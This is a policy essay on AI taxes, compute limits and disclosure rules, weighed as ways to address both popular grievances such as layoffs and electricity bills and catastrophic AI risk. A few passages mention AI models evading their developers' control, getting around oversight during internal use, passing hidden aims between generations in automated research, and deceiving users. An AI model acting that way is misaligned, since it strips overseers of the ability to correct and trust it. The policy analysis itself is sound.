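# Policy instruments that address both popular AI grievances and catastrophic AI risk

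## What do people hold against AI, and what makes it catastrophically dangerous?

Two kinds of worry drive artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States. Popular grievances are harms that many people already blame on AI, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills and damage to children. A smaller group of researchers, officials and company staff worries mainly about catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI model contributes to mass death or very large damage. Legislators and advocates have proposed taxes on AI computing, halts to data center construction, public shareholdings, stricter liability, licenses and disclosure duties. Some of these might address both worries, depending on what causes each harm.

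Many US adults hold both worries. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling group, questioned 2,140 US adults, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). At least roughly six in ten adults must therefore consider both goals that important.

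### The popular grievances

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the layoffs US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, the highest for any November since 2022. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than sixteen times the October number, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news item on the same data. From January through November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts.

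These figures are based on employers' own accounts of their plans and motives. They can include cuts that a company blames on AI but would have made anyway, and they leave out companies that quietly stop hiring. Total announced layoffs were down 41% from the year before, and CFi.CN notes that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far.

The people losing work are no longer mainly in technology. The firm's Andy Challenger observed in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI for job cuts too. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Early-career workers are hit harder than others, according to CFi.CN. Some people whose jobs are still safe are also afraid. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota,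 told Ortutay and Sanders that he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

One grievance against AI is that it raises electricity bills. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that data centers, the large buildings full of computers where AI companies run their models, already use 26% of the electricity in Virginia, compared with 4% nationally. The independent monitor of PJM Interconnection, which operates the Mid-Atlantic grid, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases, or 70% of them, to data center demand. Tran divides that sum among the region's 26 to 28 million households and gets roughly $25 to $35 a month for each. The true household figure is probably lower, since offices and factories pay part of the increase. Some analysts also blame PJM's market design, because the price spike reflected forecasts of supply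 and demand, which PJM has a record of getting wrong. Everyone in the region who pays for power bears the increase, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Water problems are far more local. Many data centers evaporate water to cool their chips, though the industry uses much less water than agriculture. In Newton County, Georgia, people near a $750 million Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated shortly after construction began. The timing suggests that construction, more than cooling, caused the damage.

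The evidence of harm to children consists largely of individual cases. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The people at risk are minors who confide in chatbots, and their families. Even politicians who resist other AI rules tend to support rules that protect children. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that the White House's March 2026 AI policy framework focused on overriding state regulation but still backed federal child safety measures.

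Concentrated wealth and power is the hardest grievance to quantify. Republican senator Josh Hawley speaks of "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent", and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accuses the big technology companies of crushing competition and hurting small businesses. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) discusses both complaints alongside the money now flowing into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates, started with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On this account, small firms and ordinary voters lose out. Tran describes one such case in Hermantown, Minnesota, where residents learned that officials had been discussing a Microsoft data center for more than a year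 without public notice.

People tend to direct their anger about all of this at data centers, the one part of the industry that a town council can refuse. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Brookings interprets the protests as a proxy for wider unease about AI and jobs.

### How companies build and run a frontier model

Catastrophic risk arises at particular points in the life of a model, and a few technical terms mark those points.

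Compute is computing power, meaning both the chips and the calculations they perform. To produce a model, a company does a training run, in which thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months. The run adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer usually then trains the model further, using methods such as fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards good results. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

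Running a model is called inference. The model takes in a user's question as tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. Every token takes a little compute, which is why companies commonly charge business customers by the token. A model working alone on a long task can use millions of tokens. Training and inference use much the same equipment in the same kind of building, so neighbors can't tell from the fan noise which one is happening.

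A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. An insurer that rents a frontier model to handle claims is not a frontier developer. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later modifications, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains. If 100,000 chips each performed a quadrillion operations a second and worked together perfectly, they would need just under twelve days to reach that threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet this description, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

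### Where catastrophic risk comes from

The same three states share a nearly word-for-word definition of catastrophic risk. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model, from development and storage to use and release, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

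- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded harm from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm that several programs caused together if the model played no material part in it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share prices is not property damage, so a stock market panic cannot meet the $1 billion test.

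The wording covers helping a person build a biological weapon, but it may not cover helping a person break into a power company. The clause on cyberattacks applies only to what a model does without meaningful supervision, and a criminal who directs the model at each step is supervising it.

Five activities contribute to catastrophic risk. Training more capable models comes first, because a model that is misused, is leaked or escapes can do harm only with the abilities it has. Harmful skills are hard to separate from useful ones, since knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher also helps someone who wants to alter a virus. McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. Compute is a rough measure of capability, and California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller models might also pose catastrophic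 risk in the future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A model can be dangerous before its release. A developer's staff use new models first, sometimes with access to the company's code and computers and without the filters a public product has. If a model evaded its controls at that stage, it would happen out of public view. For this reason, the Illinois law will require large developers to assess internal use, and specifically the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms.

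Automated AI research is a special case of internal use, in which a developer has its models write training code and run experiments for their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the time for testing shrinks. People also check a smaller part of the work, so an error or a hidden aim could pass from one model to another unnoticed. The Illinois law lists ten topics that a developer's safety plan must address, but they cover automated research only under the general heading of internal use.

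Poor security of model weights undoes other precautions. A company can filter its customers' requests, watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down, but it can do none of this to a thief who has copied the weights. The thief can run the model on other chips, fine-tune it to remove its refusals and share the weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

Deliberate misuse is another danger. McGuire writes that current models are better than the best human professionals at finding critical flaws in secure software, and that they can guide a person with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois bill, argued that such harm is no longer hypothetical and said that people had already used AI to attack a municipal water utility. Such an attack meets the statutory definition only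 if it is large enough and the model acted largely on its own.

### Where the two lists meet

As the statutes are written, the grievances and the catastrophes have little to do with each other. The $9.3 billion that PJM's monitor traced to data centers is more than nine times the threshold for property damage, but it comes from a year of higher prices, not a single incident. The 142,393 announced layoffs are not injuries in the legal sense. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's legislators even set aside more immediate harms from AI itself, such as bias and loss of privacy.

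Popular grievances and catastrophic risks overlap more in their causes than in their definitions. Job loss and automated AI research both stem from the ability to complete long office or programming tasks without help. A model with that ability can replace a junior programmer at an insurance company and can also do a day's work on its own successor. Speed makes both problems worse because it leaves workers less time to retrain and safety teams less time to test. Not every job loss has this cause, however. The system that would put Theusch out of work is built to drive trucks. It need not be a frontier model or come from a frontier developer, and it doesn't affect whether anyone can make a biological weapon.

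Concentrated power is the popular grievance that most closely matches a source of catastrophic risk. Frontier training takes so much compute that only a handful of companies can afford it, and their executives decide what to train and when to release it. When McGuire was writing, the leading US developers were voluntarily withholding their most advanced models for fear of misuse. A senator who distrusts big companies and a biologist who fears engineered viruses should both be troubled that nobody outside a company can overrule such decisions. The complaint about wealth is easier to separate from the danger, since a company could give half its profits to the public and still train whatever it liked.

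Large-scale compute contributes to both household electricity bills and a model's ability to help make a weapon, but the connection is distant. The bill depends on how much power data centers draw, where they draw it and who pays for new plants and lines, while the danger depends on what the model has learned and who can access it. Seven large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a nonbinding pledge to the White House to pay for the new generation and transmission that their data centers need. If they keep it in full, the extra $25 or $35 a month could disappear, but the model would still explain virology just as well. If a developer removed the dangerous biology from its model, nobody's bill would change. Only a measure that changed the total amount of compute, or what companies may do with it, could affect both problems.

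Harm to children and catastrophic risk often come from the same company but have little else in common. OpenAI, for example, runs a chatbot that teenagers use and also trains frontier models. But the Raines allege harm from how a chatbot talked to a boy in distress, and a small, old model can also handle such a conversation badly. Checking users' ages would not make a virus harder to build. And when a child is harmed by a companion app that a small firm runs on its own modest model, the company responsible is different too.

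Securing model weights does not address any of the popular grievances. The theft of a frontier model's weights does not immediately raise anyone's bills or put anyone out of work, and only people working for the developer or the thief are in a position to notice it.

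## When can one measure serve two goals?

A tax or limit on compute could affect both household electricity bills and frontier training runs, but change one too much and the other too little. Governments have faced this problem for decades in economic and environmental policy, and economists have worked out much of the theory of when one measure can serve two goals.

### Tinbergen's rule

Economic models usually start from known policies, such as a tax rate, and predict results, such as the level of employment. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) started instead from the results a government wants and solved for the policies that would produce them. Each target supplies one equation, and each policy instrument is one unknown. A system with fewer unknowns than equations usually has no solution, so a government generally needs at least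 as many independent instruments as targets. Two instruments are independent if the government can adjust either one without having to adjust the other.

Take an invented example. A government taxes AI companies for every hour they use a chip and gives the money to workers who have lost their jobs. It wants to raise $20 billion a year for the workers, and it also wants to cut frontier training by 32% from the level it would otherwise reach. Suppose that every 10 cents of tax raises $4 billion and cuts frontier training by 2 percentage points. If t is the tax in tens of cents, the government needs:

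4t = 20 (billions of dollars for workers)

2t = 32 (percentage cut in frontier training)

No value of t satisfies both equations. A tax of 50 cents raises the $20 billion but cuts training by only 10%, while a tax of $1.60 cuts training by 32% but raises $64 billion. One tax rate can meet both targets only if they happen to be in the right proportion, such as $20 billion and 10%. Even then, one target may later change without the other. If layoffs rose and the workers needed $30 billion, the tax would have to rise to 75 cents, which would cut training by 15% even though the danger from training had not changed.

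A second instrument solves the problem. Suppose the government also sets a legal limit on frontier training, and each percentage point the limit cuts from training reduces tax revenue by $0.2 billion. A 60-cent tax raises $24 billion and cuts training by 12%. The limit then cuts training by another 20 points and reduces revenue by $4 billion, which leaves exactly $20 billion in revenue and a 32% cut in training. Each instrument affects both targets, but the government can still meet both because it has two instruments.

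Few governments would object to extra revenue. If the targets are minimums, the $1.60 tax meets both and leaves $44 billion to spend on something else. But companies and their customers then pay $64 billion in tax, rather than $20 billion plus the cost of the limit.

Schader, Lampkin and colleagues (2014) argue in *The role of multi-target policy instruments in agri-environmental policy mixes* that a measure with several aims can cost less than separate measures, though some economists have treated Tinbergen's rule as an argument against any such measure. They modeled a government with three environmental targets and four kinds of payment to farmers. Three were specialist payments, each producing two units of progress on one target for every unit of money spent. The fourth, modeled on support for organic farming, produced one unit of progress on each of the three targets for the same money.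 One unit of progress on every target cost 1.5 units of money with the specialist payments and 1 with the organic payment. When one target was further off than the others, the cheapest plan used the organic payment until it reached the two nearer targets, then a specialist payment to finish the third. That plan cost 75, compared with 100 for specialist payments alone.

By their calculation, a dual-purpose measure is worth including if it is at least half as cost-effective on each goal as the specialist measure for that goal. The same arithmetic applies when a measure serves one goal much better than the other. Suppose a dollar spent through a compute tax did 90% as much for workers as the best employment program, and 5% as much against catastrophe as the best safety rule. The tax would fail the test, because 95 cents split between the two specialist measures would achieve the same. The test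 assumes that both specialist measures are available. If legislators will never pass the safety rule, the tax may still be worth including for its small effect on catastrophic risk.

Schader and colleagues left administrative costs out of the model. One scheme might be cheaper to run than several, but they cite data from two German states where organic support cost about as much to administer as a combination of targeted schemes.

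### When a limit beats a tax

A government must decide what kind of instrument to use as well as how many. A tax sets the price of an activity and lets companies choose how much of it to do, while a limit sets the amount and lets the cost vary. A government that knew everything could get the same result either way, but in practice it doesn't know what cutting back will cost companies. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which kind does less damage when the government guesses wrong.

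Suppose a government sets a tax that it expects to hold AI training at 100 units. Training may turn out to be more or less valuable to companies than the government thought, so the actual amount is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If each unit adds $1 million to local electricity bills, the harm averages $100 million, the same as under a fixed limit of 100. The tax is the better choice here because companies train more only when training is worth more to them. Now suppose training does almost no harm up to 110 units and $10 billion of harm beyond that. The limit is then the better choice because it prevents the $10 billion harm, which has a 50% chance of happening under the tax.

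Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax over a limit is:

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of cutting back by one more unit. C″ is how fast that cost rises as companies cut further. B″ is how fast the benefit of each further cut changes, and it is normally negative because the first cuts help most. If benefits rise in nearly a straight line, B″ is close to zero and the tax works better. If the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve, Δ is negative and the limit works better. Weitzman concluded that taxes can be a disastrous choice far more often than limits can. For instance, if an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights, a government would do better to order the planes than to offer a price and see how many arrive.

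*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) draws the same contrast for greenhouse gases. Most studies favor taxes because they treat the benefit of cutting emissions as proportional to the cut, but a catastrophic threshold is a reason to prefer limits on emissions.

Electricity costs are closer to the straight line, at least until a grid runs so short of power that it risks blackouts. Catastrophic risk looks more like a cliff, because a model that can guide a novice through making a virus is far more dangerous than one that almost can. Two of Weitzman's other results also favor taxes for electricity and limits for catastrophic risk. The case for limits is stronger when the government is unsure how strongly companies will respond to a price, and nobody knows what price would slow frontier developers that are racing one another. The case for taxes is stronger when there are many producers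 with unrelated costs, which describes the customers of data centers better than the five to eight companies with the heaviest duties under California's frontier law.

The case for a limit weakens if nobody has much idea where the dangerous point is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 500 units, each additional unit in that range adds the same small chance of crossing it. Expected harm then rises in a straight line, and the tax regains its advantage. A limit is most useful when evaluators can narrow the range.

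It also matters what the government limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. One rule sets aside most compute for customers and safety research, which cuts the share for improving models from 50% to 7.7% and lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running each dangerous model. When Gan varied the assumptions about how safety research works, the rule lowered the chance by 15 to 71 points.

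A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe would keep the danger fixed and let the delay vary. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Someone would have to measure the monthly risk, which is much harder than counting chips.

The obvious combination is a price on electricity use and a limit on frontier development. In *Prices vs quantities with multiple pollutants*, Ambec and Coria found that taxing one pollutant and setting a quota on another is sometimes the best choice when cutting one makes the other cheaper to cut. If cutting one makes the other more expensive to cut, taxes for both or quotas for both are better.

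### The double dividend

Some supporters of environmental taxes make the more ambitious claim that these taxes can both reduce pollution and make the tax system less costly to the economy, which economists call a "double dividend". Suppose a government taxes carbon emissions and uses all the money to cut income tax. Pollution falls, and the economy should benefit too, because income tax discourages work and saving. Goulder (2000) explains the attraction in *Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*. If the tax system does become less costly, a government only needs to know that the environmental benefit is greater than zero, not how large it is. Advocates of AI taxes might like the same argument, because nobody can reliably estimate catastrophic risk.

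The main objection to the double dividend is that a tax on pollution also discourages work. It raises prices, so wages buy less, much as they would after a rise in income tax. Environmental taxes also fall on a narrow range of goods, so they tend to distort the economy more for each dollar they raise. In the simplest models this damage outweighs the gain from cutting income tax, and most of the more detailed studies that Goulder surveyed found the same. The double dividend is still possible if the existing tax system has a serious flaw, such as taxing capital far too heavily compared with labor, and the reform corrects enough of it. Goulder still supports well-designed environmental taxes because their benefits to the environment can exceed their costs.

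A compute tax would likewise have to be justified by the harm it prevents or the people it helps. A government that spends the revenue on displaced workers can't use the same money to cut income tax, which is the usual source of the second dividend.

Limits raise prices too, and they bring in no money unless the government sells permits. Goulder and two colleagues estimated that the US program to reduce sulfur dioxide could have cost about 25% less if the government had auctioned its permits and used the proceeds to cut taxes. A government could also auction the right to do a fixed amount of frontier training, but the bidding would determine how much money there was for workers.

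### Four ways to serve both goals

Sometimes one action reduces two harms. Schader and colleagues give the example of strips of unfarmed land along rivers, which keep fertilizer out of the water and give wildlife somewhere to live. Reducing total AI compute might similarly lower electricity prices and slow frontier training. Tinbergen's problem of proportion is most acute in such cases, because a single setting determines both results.

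A government can also raise money from the source of one problem and spend it on the other. For example, it could tax AI services that replace workers and use the revenue to pay inspectors of frontier models. The tax need not reduce the use of those services, and it raises more if it doesn't. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite as a precedent the fees that US tobacco companies pay toward their own regulation. They warn that a legislature may spend the money on something unrelated unless the law earmarks it.

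A single disclosure may serve both goals. If a company reports that its model deceived users, a consumer agency could check whether children were among them, and a safety agency could look for signs that the developer was losing control of the model. The company would only have to investigate and write the report once. But the report can prevent harm only if someone with the power to act reads it.

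Finally, one law can package separate rules, such as age checks for chatbots in one chapter and security for model weights in another. Each goal has its own instrument, so the package satisfies Tinbergen's rule even if neither chapter serves the other's goal. Del Rio and Howlett observe in *Beyond the "Tinbergen Rule" in Policy Design* (2013) that policies increasingly come in complex packages. The chapters are connected politically, because people who care about one may vote for both.

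### Five forms of dilution

Dilution occurs when one goal is weakened by the way a measure serves the other, or by a trade between the two. In the simplest case, the measure restricts the wrong activity. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data center construction as a "double-bank shot". The bill restricts buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to hold back what models can do. Some of the effect can be lost at each step, since companies can build abroad and the bill also covers data centers that do other work. Taxes can also target the wrong activity. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, argues that tokens track the work AI displaces more steadily than compute does, but Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax mostly misses the training of new models.

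The state can also come to depend on the revenue. In the invented example, the workers' fund lost $0.2 billion for every percentage point that the limit cut from frontier training. If evaluators discovered a serious danger and wanted to cut another 30 points, the fund would lose $6 billion, or 30% of its money. Displaced workers and the treasury officials who had promised to pay them would then have a good reason to oppose the safety measure.

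A group that gets what it wants may stop campaigning. Local opponents of data centers provide much of the current political pressure on AI companies. If the companies paid for their own power plants and household electricity bills fell, many of those opponents could reasonably stop, and supporters of rules on frontier AI would have fewer allies. But a group that wins once may instead stay organized and demand more.

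Legislators may trade one goal away in bargaining. Sanders's bill would continue the construction halt until Congress passed other laws, including government review of AI products before release, protection from higher electricity rates and union labor requirements. Companies could offer to pay the electricity costs and hire union workers if Congress dropped the review requirement. A senator with angry constituents might accept, because voters would notice lower electricity bills but not a canceled safety test. Purser argues that combining so many problems in one measure makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

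The last form is an overloaded regulator. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in fiscal year 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. If an office that small also handled complaints about chatbots and electricity bills, it could hear from thousands of parents and customers. The staff would probably deal with those complaints before working on a threat that nobody writes in about, such as a biological weapon that does not exist yet.

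### Four test questions

Four questions help to show whether a proposal really serves both goals:

- What activity does the measure bind? It should be something that companies actually do, such as training or releasing a model, and it should be a cause of the harm.
- Whom does the measure pay or protect? A tax can raise billions without any of it reaching a displaced worker, and companies may pass the cost on to their customers.
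- What changes at the frontier? If a frontier developer could comply in full and still train, use and release the same models on the same dates with the same safeguards, the measure does nothing directly about catastrophic risk.
- What pressure disappears once the measure passes? Some supporters may go home satisfied, and safety advocates may have given up the concession they needed for a later bargain.

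## Can a tax on AI computing pay displaced workers and slow dangerous development?

Several members of Congress proposed taxes on AI in the second half of 2026, mainly to help people who lose their jobs to it. In an op-ed in The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". If a tax raised prices enough to slow the spread of AI at work, it might also slow the development of dangerous models, depending on which activity it falls on and how high it is.

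Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by making companies pay for the harm, to redistribute money from those who gain to those who lose, and to fund oversight. The first reason applies to external costs, which fall on people who had no part in the decision. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among these, along with higher electricity prices and lost jobs. For example, a developer keeps the profit from a powerful model, but if someone used the model to help make a virus, most of the people it killed would own no shares in the company.

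In theory, the ideal corrective tax equals the expected harm. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the tax should be $100 million. At a 1 in 100 chance, it should be $10 billion. Nobody can estimate that chance reliably, so the tax's other two purposes, helping workers and paying inspectors, are easier to put into practice because they don't require an estimate. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other AI rules, not a replacement.

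### Four things to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups possible taxes by who would pay them, from data center operators to wealthy heirs. Four of the possible targets are close to the computing: tokens, AI revenue, compute and electricity.

Under a token tax, a company that sells access to a model would pay either a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. Companies already count tokens for billing, but each developer decides how its software divides text, so a token at one company may hold more text than a token at another. If the tax were a fixed amount per token, a developer could cut its bill by packing more text into each one. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy group, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're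 in trouble". The tax would not cover training runs or employees' use of their own company's model, because neither involves a sale to a customer.

A tax on AI revenue also falls on the seller, but it covers subscriptions and other sales as well as metered tokens. Accountants already record revenue, but when a company sells a chatbot as part of an office software package, it is hard to work out how much of the revenue comes from AI. This tax doesn't cover training or in-house use either.

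A compute tax would charge the data center operator, or the company renting its chips, for each hour of chip time or each calculation. It would apply to training and in-house use because both use the chips. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes the idea but quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Efficient companies would pay less, which may do little for safety. A developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with half the calculations would owe half the tax, and the model might also fall below the 10^26-operation threshold in the state frontier laws.

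Electricity is the easiest of the four to measure, since utilities already meter it. A tax on the power that data centers use would also cover training and in-house use. But it would hit data centers that store photos or process payments too, and the power used for AI is hard to separate out. Faivre and Cen ask whether the power behind a search engine counts as AI-related if companies later train models on data from the searches.

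A hypothetical developer illustrates the difference. It sells $20 billion of AI services a year and spends $20 billion on computing, half for serving customers and half for training and in-house research. That computing uses 16 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity.

| Tax | Yearly bill | Part due to training and in-house work | Extra bill if that work doubles and sales stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
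| 3% of token sales or AI revenue | $600 million | $0 | $0 |
| 3% of computing costs | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $176 million | $88 million | $88 million |

The token tax could still affect training indirectly by leaving the developer less money to spend on it. If the developer couldn't raise its prices and took the whole $600 million from its $10 billion budget for training and research, that budget would fall by 6%. But a developer that sold nothing and kept its best model in-house to automate its research would pay no token tax, so the tax slightly favors the kind of secret internal use that worries safety researchers.

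### What lawmakers have proposed

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House on August 6, 2026. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever gives the higher figure, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported starting rates of 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue, rising once unemployment passed 5%. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. U-4 adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count.

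In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar said taxing the higher of two amounts stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, though, the token calculation would rarely matter. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at the market price would owe $200 million by the token method and $300 million by the revenue method, so it would pay $300 million. The token method gives a higher bill only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's revenue, which could happen if the company gives away a lot of usage.

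It could also happen to a company that uses its own models heavily, but only if the law counts those tokens. The sponsors' summary mentions tokens that companies "sell", PRIA's mentions tokens "processed", and the official purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is to tax token "usage". Whether the bill applies to automated AI research may depend on which of these words a court or the Treasury follows. The revenue method covers certain deals between affiliated companies, but no deal takes place when a research team uses its own employer's model.

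Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there may be no seller to tax. A company that deploys such a model to reduce workforce costs would pay instead. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with the model could therefore owe tax, but a group that fine-tuned the same model to design viruses would not.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. States, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits could apply for grants to hire people in 17 areas of public-interest work, such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Suppose each job cost $100,000 a year. One job for each of the 142,393 announced layoffs that employers had blamed on AI by the end of November would cost about $14 billion a year. Raising that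 much with a 3% tax would require about $475 billion in taxable sales. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, jobs for the roughly 1.7 million additional unemployed people would cost about $170 billion a year, so the tax rate has to rise with unemployment for the program to keep up.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the largest technology companies would pay three new taxes: on digital advertising revenue, on AI use as measured by the data that models generate, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would start the AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. The money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks and pay for routes into jobs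 that depend on human judgment or physical presence. Under this bill, a developer could double its model training without owing more tax on advertising or generated data. It might owe less tax on its profits, because the expense of training would reduce them.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax comes closer to a charge on training. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a "low single-digit" tax on the gross receipts (revenue before costs) of US data center operators. A company that trains a model in its own data center receives no payment for that work, so the proposal includes a minimum taxable amount. This minimum would combine part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on the minimum or its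 actual receipts, whichever was higher.

This minimum would cover operators with, for example, more than $25 billion in data center assets. It would also cover any data center that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. If the hypothetical developer owned its data centers, its $20 billion of computing costs plus a 20% markup would come to $24 billion. A 3% tax on that amount would be $720 million, half of it from training and in-house work.

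Wyden's staff did not design the tax to slow development, and they wrote that their proposals "will not end data center development". In October, Wyden released draft legislation that would also take away tax breaks for data centers, including research credits and immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment. A companion bill would expand unemployment insurance and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

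Ending the equipment deduction would not provide steady money for such a program. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation paper, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that a similar rule in a bill by Senator Mark Warner would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. However, it would lose money in the last three of those years, because companies would take the same deductions later.

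None of these bills is close to passing. Casar's is before two House committees, Kelly's had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it, and Wyden's tax is a draft from the minority side of the committee.

Virginia has gone further, with what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax directly on data centers' electricity use. Particle News' *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power* reports that data centers pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, and the state collects at most $600 million a year. Use beyond about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year therefore brings in no more tax. Legislators also kept a sales tax exemption for data centers worth nearly $2 billion a year, so even at the cap the new tax recovers only about 30% of what the state gives up. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) suggests that other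 states could also keep their incentives to build data centers but charge for the costs of operation.

The Virginia tax would hardly affect a frontier training run. For example, 100,000 chips drawing 150 megawatts for 90 days would use 324 million kilowatt-hours and incur about $3.6 million in tax. If the run cost $1 billion, the tax would add less than 0.4%. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax at nearly the same rate, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as affordable housing and public lands.

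A tax on electricity could do more to lower household bills. In its *Response to Senator Wyden's data center tax proposal* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen suggested lowering the tax for operators that reduce residential rates by at least 1%, and using some of the revenue to cut poorer households' bills.

### Enforcing a token tax

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a detailed case for taxing tokens. They worry that AI will reduce the wage tax revenue that governments depend on and hold down living standards, as happened in Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew rapidly but wages did not. Their tax would be a percentage of the customer's token bill. Rates would vary between families of models, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some models and languages than in others.

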